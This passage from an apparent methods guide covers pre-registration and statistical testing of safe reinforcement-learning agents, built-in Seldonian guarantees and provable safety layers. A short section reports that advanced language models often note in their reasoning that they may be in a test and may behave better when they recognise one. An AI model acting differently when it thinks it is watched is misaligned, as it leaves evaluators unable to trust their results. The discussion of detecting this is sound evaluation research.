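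The simplest safeguard for training runs is to treat the runs already seen as a pilot and test only new ones. The team in the running example could use its five runs to estimate σ, lower the training limit to 20, train 30 new agents and test only those against 25. If the new agents have a true mean of 20 and σ is still about 9, the study has nearly 90% power. Thirty runs also give a 95% chance of including at least one case of a failure that occurs in one run out of ten.

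## What does pre-registration add when experiments are cheap to repeat?

A plan to train 30 new agents and test them against a limit of 25 protects against lucky results only if the team follows it. If the costs are too high, the team could drop a bad run, average over a different part of training or report another task, and readers would see only the version that passed. Pre-registration makes such changes visible. According to *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), researchers record their hypotheses, design and planned analysis on a public platform that dates the record before they start the experiments, then follow the plan as closely as they can and report any departures.

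### What registration changed in medicine

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US institute. The public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
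| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart disease. If the investigators had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, almost half of these trials might have reported a success, close to the earlier 57%.

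Registration probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Approvals of new heart drugs were also declining from about 1998, and the later trials may have tested weaker treatments. Tougher comparisons don't explain the drop, because Kaplan and Irvin found that the share of trials with a placebo group hardly changed. Funding for 18 of the 25 registered trials began before the registry existed, so those investigators can't have registered before they started, but they could still have committed to a main outcome before they saw the results.

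Pre-registration also doesn't bind researchers to anything they leave out of the registration. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Reinaud, Mavoungou and colleagues, 2025) examined 266 non-inferiority trials that finished between 2010 and 2015. Researchers gave a margin at registration for only eight of them (3.0%). They added one later for another 31, in 20 cases after collecting the last data on the main outcome, and never entered one for the other 227. Yet 94% of the published reports gave a margin. Of 327 trials registered in 2022 and 2023, still only 9.2% had a margin at registration.

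Only five trials gave a margin both at registration and in the publication, and all five gave the same one, so this comparison doesn't show that investigators changed their margins. An earlier study that Reinaud and colleagues cite compared publications with the protocols that investigators had sent to ethics committees, and the margins differed in 9% of cases. For most trials, a reader of the registry can't tell whether the margin changed. Reinaud and colleagues want registries to make the margin a mandatory field.

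### Seven choices in safe reinforcement learning

A team that trains agents has at least as much freedom in its choices as a team that tests drugs. The table shows how seven common choices can change the verdict if the team makes them after seeing the results.

| Choice | How it can change the verdict |
|---|---|
| Seeds | Three of the ten possible sets of three runs from the running example pass the t-test, although all five runs together fail it. |
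| Checkpoint | Training saves many versions of a policy, and the team can keep the one with the lowest measured cost, which is partly luck. |
| Limit | A team that picks its limit afterwards can always find one that the method meets. |
| Hyperparameters | If 20 settings all have a true mean cost of exactly 25, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes a test at the 5% level. |
| Tasks | The team can leave out tasks that the method fails, or add easy ones that even an unconstrained agent passes. |
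| Averaging window | Cost at the end of training can differ from average cost over the last part of it. |
| Failed runs | Without the run that scored 38, the upper bound in the running example falls from 31 to about 22. |

With only two options for each choice, there are 128 ways to get from the experiments to a result. Even an honest researcher can benefit from this, because each choice may seem reasonable at the time and people tend to stop looking for problems once they get the result they hoped for.

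### One comparison, four p-values

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, give enough detail to show how the averaging window can affect a result. They trained simulated cars using PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 25 and epochs of 20,000 steps. They added a reward bonus from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description. On a racing task, they compared five runs with CLIP to three that used a measure of novelty instead.

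| Cost averaged over | Difference in mean cost | Welch's t-test, two-sided | Permutation test, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last ten epochs | 24.2 lower with CLIP | p = 0.034 | p = 0.018 |
| Final epoch only | 23.3 lower with CLIP | p = 0.13 | p = 0.036 |

The permutation test counts how many of the 56 ways of dividing the eight runs into groups of five and three give a difference at least as large as the observed one, in the predicted direction. The size of the difference hardly depends on the window, but a team free to choose the window after seeing the results could report either a significant improvement or no clear difference.

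The choice of window also affects whether an algorithm meets the limit. In two runs of PPO-Lagrangian without CLIP, the mean cost was 20.9 at the final epoch and 41.4 over the last ten epochs. In two runs of CPO, the figures were 23.0 and 26.5. Both algorithms therefore meet the limit at the final epoch but exceed it over the last ten.

Tetteh and Fleming also trained their own method twice with the same five seeds and settings. In one set, four runs were within the limit at the final epoch and four were within it over the last ten epochs, but a different run exceeded it under each measure. In the other set, three runs were within the limit at the final epoch and all five were within it over the last ten. The number of runs within the limit is therefore three, four or five out of five, depending on the set and the window.

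We know this because Tetteh and Fleming published both windows and the cost of every run. Neither window is ideal for a claim about finished policies, since both use costs from training. It is better to test the final policy on new episodes, as they also did, and to specify this test in advance.

### Failed runs and intention-to-treat analysis

One run in the same study stopped after 39 of its 50 epochs and left only its untrained starting policy on disk. Excluding this policy lowers the mean cost of its group of three from 117.1, far above the limit, to 21.6, which is below it. Tetteh and Fleming left it out of that summary and gave a good reason, since an untrained policy isn't a product of the method. But a team could also find a plausible reason, after seeing the results, to exclude the run that scored 38 in the running example.

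Intention-to-treat analysis in medical trials counts every patient in their assigned group, even if they stopped taking the drug. Patients who stop may be sicker or have worse side effects, so leaving them out can make a drug look better than it is. The equivalent for agents is to count every training run the team started.

Intention-to-treat analysis has a known weakness in non-inferiority trials. It includes patients who don't take their assigned drug, which makes the two groups more alike and helps the new drug pass. Reinaud and colleagues could identify the main analysis in 195 publications, of which 108 counted only patients who had followed the protocol and 70 used intention-to-treat. A test against a fixed limit doesn't have this weakness because it has no second group, and dropping a high-cost run makes the test easier to pass.

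Still, a power cut is not evidence about a training method. A sensible rule is to exclude a run only if a buyer would notice the fault before using the policy. If training halts with an error, the warehouse owner would just train again, so the study can do the same. But a run has to count if training finishes normally and the policy then drives through hazards, because the owner would get no warning.

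Some recent registrations include such rules. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained small language models and defined in advance when a result would be "unscoreable". One of their predictions came true in all three runs, but they didn't count it as a success because the experiment had also damaged unrelated abilities in two of them. They might have counted it if they had written the rule after seeing the results.

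*Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026), a deep reinforcement learning study, set a cost above which a run counted as diverged and planned a follow-up at a quarter of the learning rate if that happened. The main prediction "failed completely". In one part of the study, three of five runs ended in none of the three outcomes the plan had listed. A registration should therefore also say how to treat unexpected results, for example by counting any unlisted outcome against the claim.

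### If a run costs a dollar

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues for pre-registration in a field where experiments are very cheap. Researchers in this field run psychological and economic experiments on language models, often using them as stand-ins for people. To show how much the design can matter, Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the tendency to pull an estimate towards a number seen beforehand. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 versions of the experiment.

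On Vaccaro's scale, 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' results ranged from below 0 to above 1, so a researcher could pick a defensible design and report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse. Some of this range must reflect real differences between models and questions. The simulation shows that a researcher who searched for a particular result would usually find it, but not how often researchers do this.

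In Vaccaro's template, researchers state the exact model version, the full prompts and settings, the main outcome, the test, the decision rule and how they will handle unusable answers. They also report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and confirm that data collection hasn't begun. If the design depends on pilot results, they write down the rule for each next step. Most of this also applies to trained agents, with the code version, hyperparameters and training length in place of the prompts.

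The main objection comes from the economists Horton and colleagues, quoted by Vaccaro, who argue that registration helps in traditional research because high fixed costs discourage researchers from trying many versions of an experiment. When an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they write, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because researchers can keep trying versions until one works, and readers never see the others. She compares this with meta-analysis, the pooling of published studies, where medical researchers widely support registering the plan first even though reanalysis costs almost nothing.

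The objection is stronger if other people repeat the work. Suppose a team tried 20 unsafe settings and published one that passed by luck. If a second team runs the published code with new seeds, that setting has at most a 5% chance of passing again. This check needs no registration, but someone has to run it, and Vaccaro doubts that reviewers with tight deadlines will. Repetition also doesn't correct a limit that the first team chose to fit its data, because the second team will use the same limit.

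Training runs in safe reinforcement learning are often expensive to repeat. Tetteh and Fleming's racing runs took about 20 hours each, and all their training took more than 4,200 GPU hours. Once the runs have finished, though, a team can change the averaging window or drop a run in seconds, so these choices most need to be registered, however expensive the training was.

#### Exploring first and registering later

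A team could also explore privately, find a version that passes, and then register it as a new study. To address this, Vaccaro asks for the pilot history in her template. She accepts that researchers can lie about it, but argues that a public record makes lying riskier.

For trained agents, running exploratory experiments before registration does no harm if the registered study uses new runs, because luck in the old runs doesn't carry over. Reusing seeds is a problem because a seed can reproduce the same run on the same code and hardware, as the GzDRL experiments showed. A team could therefore find 30 seeds that pass and then register exactly those. The team can rule this out by deriving its seeds from a public random number that doesn't exist yet, such as the result of a named lottery draw a week after registration.

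#### The effect on exploratory research

Many useful findings come from unplanned exploration, which a strict plan might discourage. Vaccaro answers that researchers may explore freely if they label the results as exploratory. For example, *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) ran the four registered tests, then filed an addendum with further experiments and marked every result from the addendum as exploratory.

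Registration takes time, and a team that thinks of a better analysis halfway through still has to report the one it planned. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, note that registration can cause stress and lengthen projects, although researchers who have tried it generally recommend it. Registering every experiment on why one run in five learns to cut through hazards would be a waste. The case for registration is much stronger for the final study, on which the team bases its claim that the method is safe.

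### Registered studies in machine learning

NeurIPS hosted workshops on pre-registration in 2020 and 2021. Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020), in *The pre-registration experiment*, objected to a system that rewards researchers for beating the best previous score. The description of the second workshop, NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop*, calls the 2020 pilot a success and says reviewers would judge a proposal by its arguments and experimental design, since there were no results yet to compare. The 2020 papers fill a volume of proceedings, but the idea didn't spread to the main conferences. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe the workshops as small initiatives with few submissions, and report that AI venues don't require registration.

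In 2026, several teams voluntarily registered studies of learning agents. One of the most complete registrations is for *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026), a study of pricing programs. Before the first of 40 confirmatory runs, the team registered its hypotheses, statistic, smallest effect of interest, possible verdicts and stopping rule, along with a frozen copy of the code. The paper's appendix lists every departure from the plan.

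*Sandman* (2026) describes a service that runs sandboxes for training AI agents. Before comparing two ways of running the service, the team fixed the wording of each possible conclusion. The 95% interval for the difference was −4.22 to −0.43 points. The team used the wording it had registered for that result and added that the result did not show equivalence. It also disclosed that it had relaunched one run after a communication fault and repeated two evaluations after hardware errors.

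A pre-registered plan can change many times and still have value. *Externalise the Memory* (2026), a study of where a robot-like agent should store its experience, made at least 15 numbered amendments to its plan. One dealt with a simulator that silently reset itself after 720 steps, so some successes came after a reset. The team registered this amendment before the runs it covered. A reader has to check the timing of every such change, which is tedious but possible.

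The weak point of a pre-registration is often proving when the plan was written. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), a reinforcement learning study, comes with its plans and their hashes, short codes that change if anyone edits the file. But a hash doesn't show when someone wrote the file, and the paper acknowledges that the "lock times are self-reported". The 43 runs in its registered rounds took 18 minutes each on average, so a researcher could easily try an experiment before writing the plan for it. There is no sign that this happened, but readers have to trust the reported times.

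An outside registry can confirm when a plan was registered, but not when the experiments were run. The microcontroller study registered its plan on the Open Science Framework, a public research platform, on 13 August 2026, and the earliest run in its results file is from 24 August. Only the author's own records support the second date. For agents, drawing the seeds after registration would also show that training came later, since nobody can train with a seed that hasn't been drawn yet.

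### A registration for the running example

The table contains a registration for a new study of the method in the running example. The numbers of runs and episodes follow from the earlier calculations.

| Item | Registered entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The training method has a true mean episode cost below 25. This is a claim about the method, not about any single policy. |
| Estimand | The mean total cost of a 1,000-step episode, over seeds and random floor layouts, for the final policy after 10 million training steps. Each step lost to a fall counts as a cost of 1. |
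| Limit | 25, with no added margin. The agents train against a stricter limit of 20. |
| History | Five pilot runs with a training limit of 25 had mean costs of 14, 18, 19, 22 and 38. None of them enters the test. An attached list gives every other setting that the team tried. |
| Code | A frozen archive of the training and analysis code, with its hash. |
| Runs | 30. The seeds come from a named lottery draw one week after registration, by a formula in the archive. |
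| Episodes | 200 per run, on new layouts, with the final policy only. |
| Bound | The one-sided 95% t bound, from the 30 run means. |
| Controls | Ten runs with no cost limit. The lower 95% bound on their mean cost must be above 25, and the method must earn at least half their mean reward. Otherwise the team makes no safety claim. |
| Failed runs | If a machine fault stops a run, the team restarts it with the same seed. If training halts with an error of its own, the next seed on the list replaces it. Every run that finishes training counts, whatever its cost. If more than three runs need replacing, the team makes no safety claim. |
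| Stopping rule | Nobody looks at test costs until all 30 runs are complete. The team adds no runs afterwards. |
| Other results | The cost of every run, and the share of runs above 25 with its Clopper–Pearson bound. For this share, replaced runs count as unsafe. |
| If the bound is below 25 | "With 95% confidence, the method's mean cost in this environment is below 25." |
| If the bound is 25 or higher | "Thirty runs did not show that the method is within the limit." If the lower 95% bound is also above 25, the team reports that the method exceeds the limit. |

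If the new runs vary as much as the pilot runs did, their average must be below about 22.1 for the method to pass. A pass would support only the claim about the mean. If run means are normally distributed around 20 with the pilot's spread, about 30% of the policies will still have costs above 25. A team that wants to claim at least 95% of its policies are within the limit should register that claim instead and plan at least 59 runs.

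A method with a true mean of 20 still has about a one-in-ten chance of failing this test. If it fails, the team may register a second study with new seeds, but it should report both studies, because the chance that an unsafe method passes at least once rises with every attempt.

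## What can a passed test not show, and what do built-in guarantees add?

If the 30 new agents pass the registered test with an upper bound of 24, the team can claim that the method's mean cost in the test environment is below 25. But the warehouse owner wants to know whether a robot will do harm in the warehouse, and it could do serious harm there even if that claim is true.

### Harms that the cost leaves out

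A test measures only what the environment counts as cost. In the running example, cost is the time spent in hazards. A robot that avoids every hazard but parks in front of a fire exit therefore has a cost of zero, and training more agents would not reveal the problem.

Experts sometimes disagree about what a safety test should count. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* examines a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers found no expert consensus on safety constraints, and no simulator good enough to explore safe limits without risk to patients. They therefore used expert opinion and the literature to choose four undesirable scenarios, in which a patient gets too much or too little of one of two treatments. A system that avoids all four could still harm patients in other ways.

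Clinical trials have the same weakness, and investigators reduce it by recording more than the main outcome. CAP-IT did this and found that coughs lasted longer with the short course of antibiotics. A robotics team can similarly log near misses and blocked exits, and have someone watch a random sample of episodes. If this reveals a new kind of harm, the team needs to add it to the cost and run another study before claiming that the harm is rare.

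### Conditions that the test did not sample

A trial's result applies most directly to patients like those who took part. In 1999, a large trial found that the drug spironolactone reduced deaths from severe heart failure. Doctors in Ontario then prescribed it much more widely, and hospital admissions for dangerously high potassium, a known side effect, rose sharply. Many of the new patients were older than those in the trial, and their doctors monitored them less closely.

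Conditions can also change once a system is in use. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes software that predicted sudden kidney injury from health records and became less accurate as patterns of disease changed.

A confidence bound does not account for such changes. Suppose a robot has a mean cost of 20 in quiet aisles and 60 in crowded ones. If 5% of the test episodes are in crowded aisles, the overall mean in the test is 22, which is within the limit. If 20% of the warehouse's trips are in crowded aisles, the mean there is 28.

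The team can handle this change by reporting the two costs separately. The owner can then calculate that the robot stays within the limit if at most 12.5% of trips are through crowded aisles. This doesn't work for conditions that nobody thought to include, so the owner should also keep measuring cost after deployment, for example with the confidence sequences described earlier. Monitoring detects a problem only after some harm has occurred, which is a good reason to start with a few robots.

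### Failures too rare or too grave to sample

Showing that a robot hits a person on fewer than one trip in a million would take about three million ordinary trips without a collision. The team can run fewer trips by staging the dangerous situation. Suppose a person steps in front of the robot on one trip in 10,000. If the robot stops in all 299 staged encounters, its collision rate is below 1% per encounter with 95% confidence. Multiplying the two rates gives less than one collision in a million trips.

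This calculation replaces three million trips with 299 staged encounters, but it also assumes that the team knows how often people step in front of the robot and that the staged encounters resemble real ones. It covers only this type of collision. For the most serious harms, the team has to use dummies or a simulator, because nobody should endanger people to measure how often a robot injures them. The strength of the claim then depends on how closely the dummies or simulator match real conditions.

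### When the test affects the result

The calculations so far assume that a policy acts the same during a test as afterwards. Evaluators reported in 2026 that advanced language models often mention in their written reasoning that they may be in a test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, running more episodes makes the estimate more precise but no less misleading. A small robot controller probably has no concept of a test, but it might respond to lighting or textures that occur only in the simulator.

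Evaluators can build tests from records of real use and check whether the agent's behaviour changes when they add or remove signs that it is being tested. These checks may reveal that the agent behaves differently in tests than in real use, but finding no difference doesn't prove that it behaves the same.

Setting a pass mark can also lead an algorithm to do only just well enough to pass. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2019) describes algorithms that predict job applicants' aptitude, with a limit on how much their errors can differ between two groups. With plenty of data, the algorithms tended to end up just under the limit, although the real aim was to discriminate as little as possible. One version therefore also penalises discrimination below the limit.

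Finishing just under a limit is a concern mainly if the limit is arbitrary. It is a bigger concern if developers tune their agents to the test layouts, because the measured cost then understates the cost on other layouts. Testing on layouts the developers haven't seen prevents this.

### Building the test into learning

The tests described so far usually come after training, but Thomas and colleagues make the test part of the learning algorithm. In an earlier version of their work, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), they noted that it is generally impossible to guarantee that a machine learning algorithm will never cause undesirable behaviour. They therefore aim to prevent it with high probability. They call their algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

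The user supplies a function g, which is positive when a solution is unacceptable, and a permitted error rate δ. For a safety limit, g is J_C − d. The algorithm, a, must satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the data it learns from. If the user collected many datasets and ran the algorithm on each, at most a share δ of the runs should return an unacceptable solution. A typical algorithm has three steps:

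1. It splits the data into two parts. In one of the aptitude algorithms, the first part has 20% of the data and the second has 80%.
2. It uses the first part to choose a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the test. The version based on the t-test doubles the usual allowance for uncertainty here, to make a failure in the next step less likely.
3. It uses the second part to calculate an upper confidence bound for g. If the bound is at most zero, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

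The second part of the data must not influence which candidate is chosen, because a candidate tends to look better on the data used to choose it.

The team in the running example could use a built-in test like this to support a method claim. Suppose every training run ends with 100 new test episodes and releases its policy only if the upper bound is below 25. With the earlier results, runs 1, 2 and 3 would release their policies, and runs 4 and 5 would not. A policy over the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing, so at most 5% of runs release an unsafe policy, however badly training goes. Without the built-in test, the team would need 59 safe runs in a row to support the same claim.

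This guarantee covers all training runs, and a run that returns "No Solution Found" counts as safe, so fewer than 95% of the released policies may be safe. Suppose 90% of training runs produce a policy just over the limit, with a 5% chance of passing, and the other 10% produce a safe policy with a 50% chance of passing. Then 4.5% of all runs release an unsafe policy and 5% release a safe one, so almost half of the released policies are unsafe. The guarantee no longer holds if the team keeps retraining until a policy passes.

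The bound in the third step determines how much data the algorithm needs. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm Seldonian only if its bounds hold without doubtful assumptions, as Hoeffding's inequality does, and quasi-Seldonian if they rely on approximations, such as the t-test. In simulations of the aptitude problem, the Hoeffding version needed about 300,000 applicants to return a solution more than half the time, while the t-test version needed about 10,000. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) makes the same distinction between "safe" and "semi-safe" algorithms, and adds that the guarantee must hold however the user tunes the hyperparameters.

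*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) extends this kind of guarantee to training. Before each update, the algorithm runs the current policy for enough episodes to estimate its cost and how changing the policy would affect that cost. If the current policy is safe, the next one is also safe with a probability the user chooses. This probability applies to a single update, so with 99.9% per update and independent errors, the chance that 1,000 updates in a row are all safe could be as low as 37%.

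#### High-confidence training for language models

Chittepu and colleagues call their Seldonian method for language models HC-RLHF. It uses human comparisons of responses to train a reward model, which scores helpfulness, and a cost model, which scores harmfulness. During training, the constraint applies to the mean cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation, to give the candidate some margin in the final safety test.

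One experiment checked the guarantee by running the algorithm 30 times on a small model, with a permitted error rate of 10%. No run returned an unsafe model. If the runs were independent, this would give a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, just below the promised 10%. But the runs used resampled versions of the same data, so they are weaker evidence than 30 independent runs. All 30 candidates also passed the safety test, so the experiment couldn't show whether the test would have stopped an unsafe model (it lacked assay sensitivity).

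A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, a similar method that has no safety test. Both produced safe models at the three loosest of five limits, but only HC-RLHF did so at the two strictest. Each result comes from a single run, so the difference could be due to chance.

HC-RLHF's most important assumption is that the cost model measures harm correctly. Training and the safety test both use this model, so both can miss a kind of harm that it underrates. In a partly independent check, the language model GPT-4 compared the harmlessness of responses to 100 prompts. HC-RLHF's responses were rated better on 46 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29, with 25 ties. A sign test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.06, which is weak evidence of an improvement.

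The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts will continue to resemble those in the data. Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful prompts may become more common, or that users may rephrase them to avoid detection.

Built-in tests are less useful to someone who buys a finished policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but can't regulate one that another algorithm trained. The buyer can still run the safety test on new data, but the test offers no way to repair a policy that fails.

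### Guarantees against a baseline

Thomas and colleagues also built an algorithm that adjusts insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes. It starts with data collected under an existing treatment policy, and changes the policy only if it is confident that low blood sugar won't become more common. If J_C is the expected amount of low blood sugar, the requirement is

J_C(new) − J_C(initial) ≤ 0.

This is a non-inferiority claim with a margin of zero.

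Thomas and colleagues compared the Seldonian algorithm with a standard one in 200 trials on a simulated patient. The standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalized it. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. If no trial in 200 fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1.5%. Thomas and colleagues say that neither algorithm is meant for direct clinical use.

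#### Safe policy improvement

Safe policy improvement allows the new policy to be slightly worse than the baseline. In the form used by Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, an algorithm learns offline, and its new policy must satisfy

Pr(ρ(new) ≥ ρ(baseline) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where ρ is expected total reward. The permitted loss, ζ, is a non-inferiority margin. The same form works for cost if the inequality limits an increase instead of a loss. Like any comparison with a reference agent, it doesn't show that the new policy is within an absolute limit.

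The guarantee can require an enormous amount of data. One sufficient condition is that every combination of a state and an action occurs at least

N = 8V²/(ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ)

times in the data. Here V is the largest possible total reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. One of Laroche and colleagues' test environments is a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves and a discount factor of 0.95. If V is 1, the margin is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, each combination of square and move has to occur about 8.2 million times.

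Their algorithm, SPIBB, doesn't need this much data for every combination. Where an action is too rare in the data, SPIBB copies the baseline's probability of choosing it and looks for improvements only among the other actions. The user sets the threshold for "too rare". A lower threshold allows more changes but weakens the guarantee.

Laroche and colleagues tested their algorithms by generating a dataset and training on it 100,000 times, and they reported the average of the worst 1% of runs as well as the overall mean. A variant of SPIBB with no theoretical guarantee was even safer than the version with one. A guarantee therefore does not prove that a method is the safest available, and only experiments can compare methods in this way.

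A published guarantee can also be wrong. Researchers described Soft-SPIBB, a later and more flexible version of SPIBB, as provably safe, and two other papers repeated the claim. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) then showed in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* that the proof relies on an assumption that isn't true in general.

The assumption limits how much more uncertain the next step can be than the present one. In the counterexample, a single starting state leads to one of n end states with equal probability. Each end state appears in only about 1/n of the records, so its uncertainty is about √n times that of the starting state. With a discount factor of 0.95, two end states are enough to violate the assumption.

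The failed proof doesn't show that Soft-SPIBB is unsafe. Scholl and colleagues produced a corrected version with a valid proof, but found that its bounds, like those of the other provably safe algorithms they tested, needed huge amounts of data to be useful. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the data requirement for this kind of guarantee as substantial.

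### Proof from a model of the system

A proof can cover situations that no test has sampled, if someone knows how the system works. Yun and colleagues developed PS2-RL for vehicles with known equations of motion. It starts from a small base set of states in which a simple controller provably keeps the vehicle safe. For a vehicle in a lane, these are states where it is near the centre, moving at a moderate speed and pointing roughly ahead. Reinforcement learning then trains a backup policy to return the vehicle to the base set quickly without leaving the lane.

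A second policy drives the vehicle. At each step it proposes an action, and the equations predict the path that the backup policy would take from the vehicle's present state. A safety layer then changes the proposed action only as much as needed to keep a safe path back to the base set available. This method does not require a proof that the backup policy is good, because a poor one only shrinks the region in which the vehicle is allowed to drive.

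Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL on the lane task and on a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) flying a loop under a ceiling. It broke no constraint in 10,000 episodes on either task, and it followed the intended path more closely than the other methods that were always safe. On the lane task, its typical sideways error was 0.53 metres, compared with 1.11 metres for an agent trained with a high penalty for violations.

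They also removed the safety layer from the trained quadrotor controller, and the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 0%. The policy had not learned to stay safe without the layer, so a fault in the layer would be dangerous. When they instead added the layer only after training, every episode was safe but the tracking errors were 41–45% larger.

PS2-RL's proof covers every policy whose actions pass through the safety layer, even an untrained one, so the 10,000 episodes mainly check that the code and its approximations work. Such checks are necessary because MPS, which Yun and colleagues class as provably safe, still had violations on the lane task.

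The proof assumes that the vehicle moves exactly as the equations predict and starts in a state from which the backup policy can recover. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics, constraints that depend on perception, and tests on real hardware to future work. If a robot's wheels slip on a wet warehouse floor, the escape path that the equations predict may not exist.

A proof may also cover the wrong property. *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* describes a safety layer that keeps every insulin dose, and every change in dose, within programmed bounds. The paper states that these bounds do not guarantee a safe blood sugar level, which is what matters to the patient.

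### Which assumptions still need testing?

Each guarantee leaves some questions that only measurements can answer.

| Guarantee | Main assumptions | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| HC-RLHF | The cost model measures harm, and prompts don't change. | People's ratings of a random sample of responses, repeated with recent prompts |
| Safe policy improvement | The environment is the same as when the data were recorded, and the baseline is acceptable. | The baseline's present cost, compared with the safety limit |
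| PS2-RL | The equations of motion are exact, and the controller knows the vehicle's true state. | The difference between predicted and actual movement on the real vehicle |

The last of these measurements can be much more informative than counting accidents. A robot may go years without hitting anyone, but the team can compare its actual position with the one predicted by the equations every second it drives. The team could widen the safety distances to allow for errors of up to, say, five centimetres, prove that the robot is safe with errors up to that size, and then test how often larger ones occur. If none of 299 independent trips included a larger error, the team could claim with 95% confidence that at most 1% of trips under the same conditions include one.
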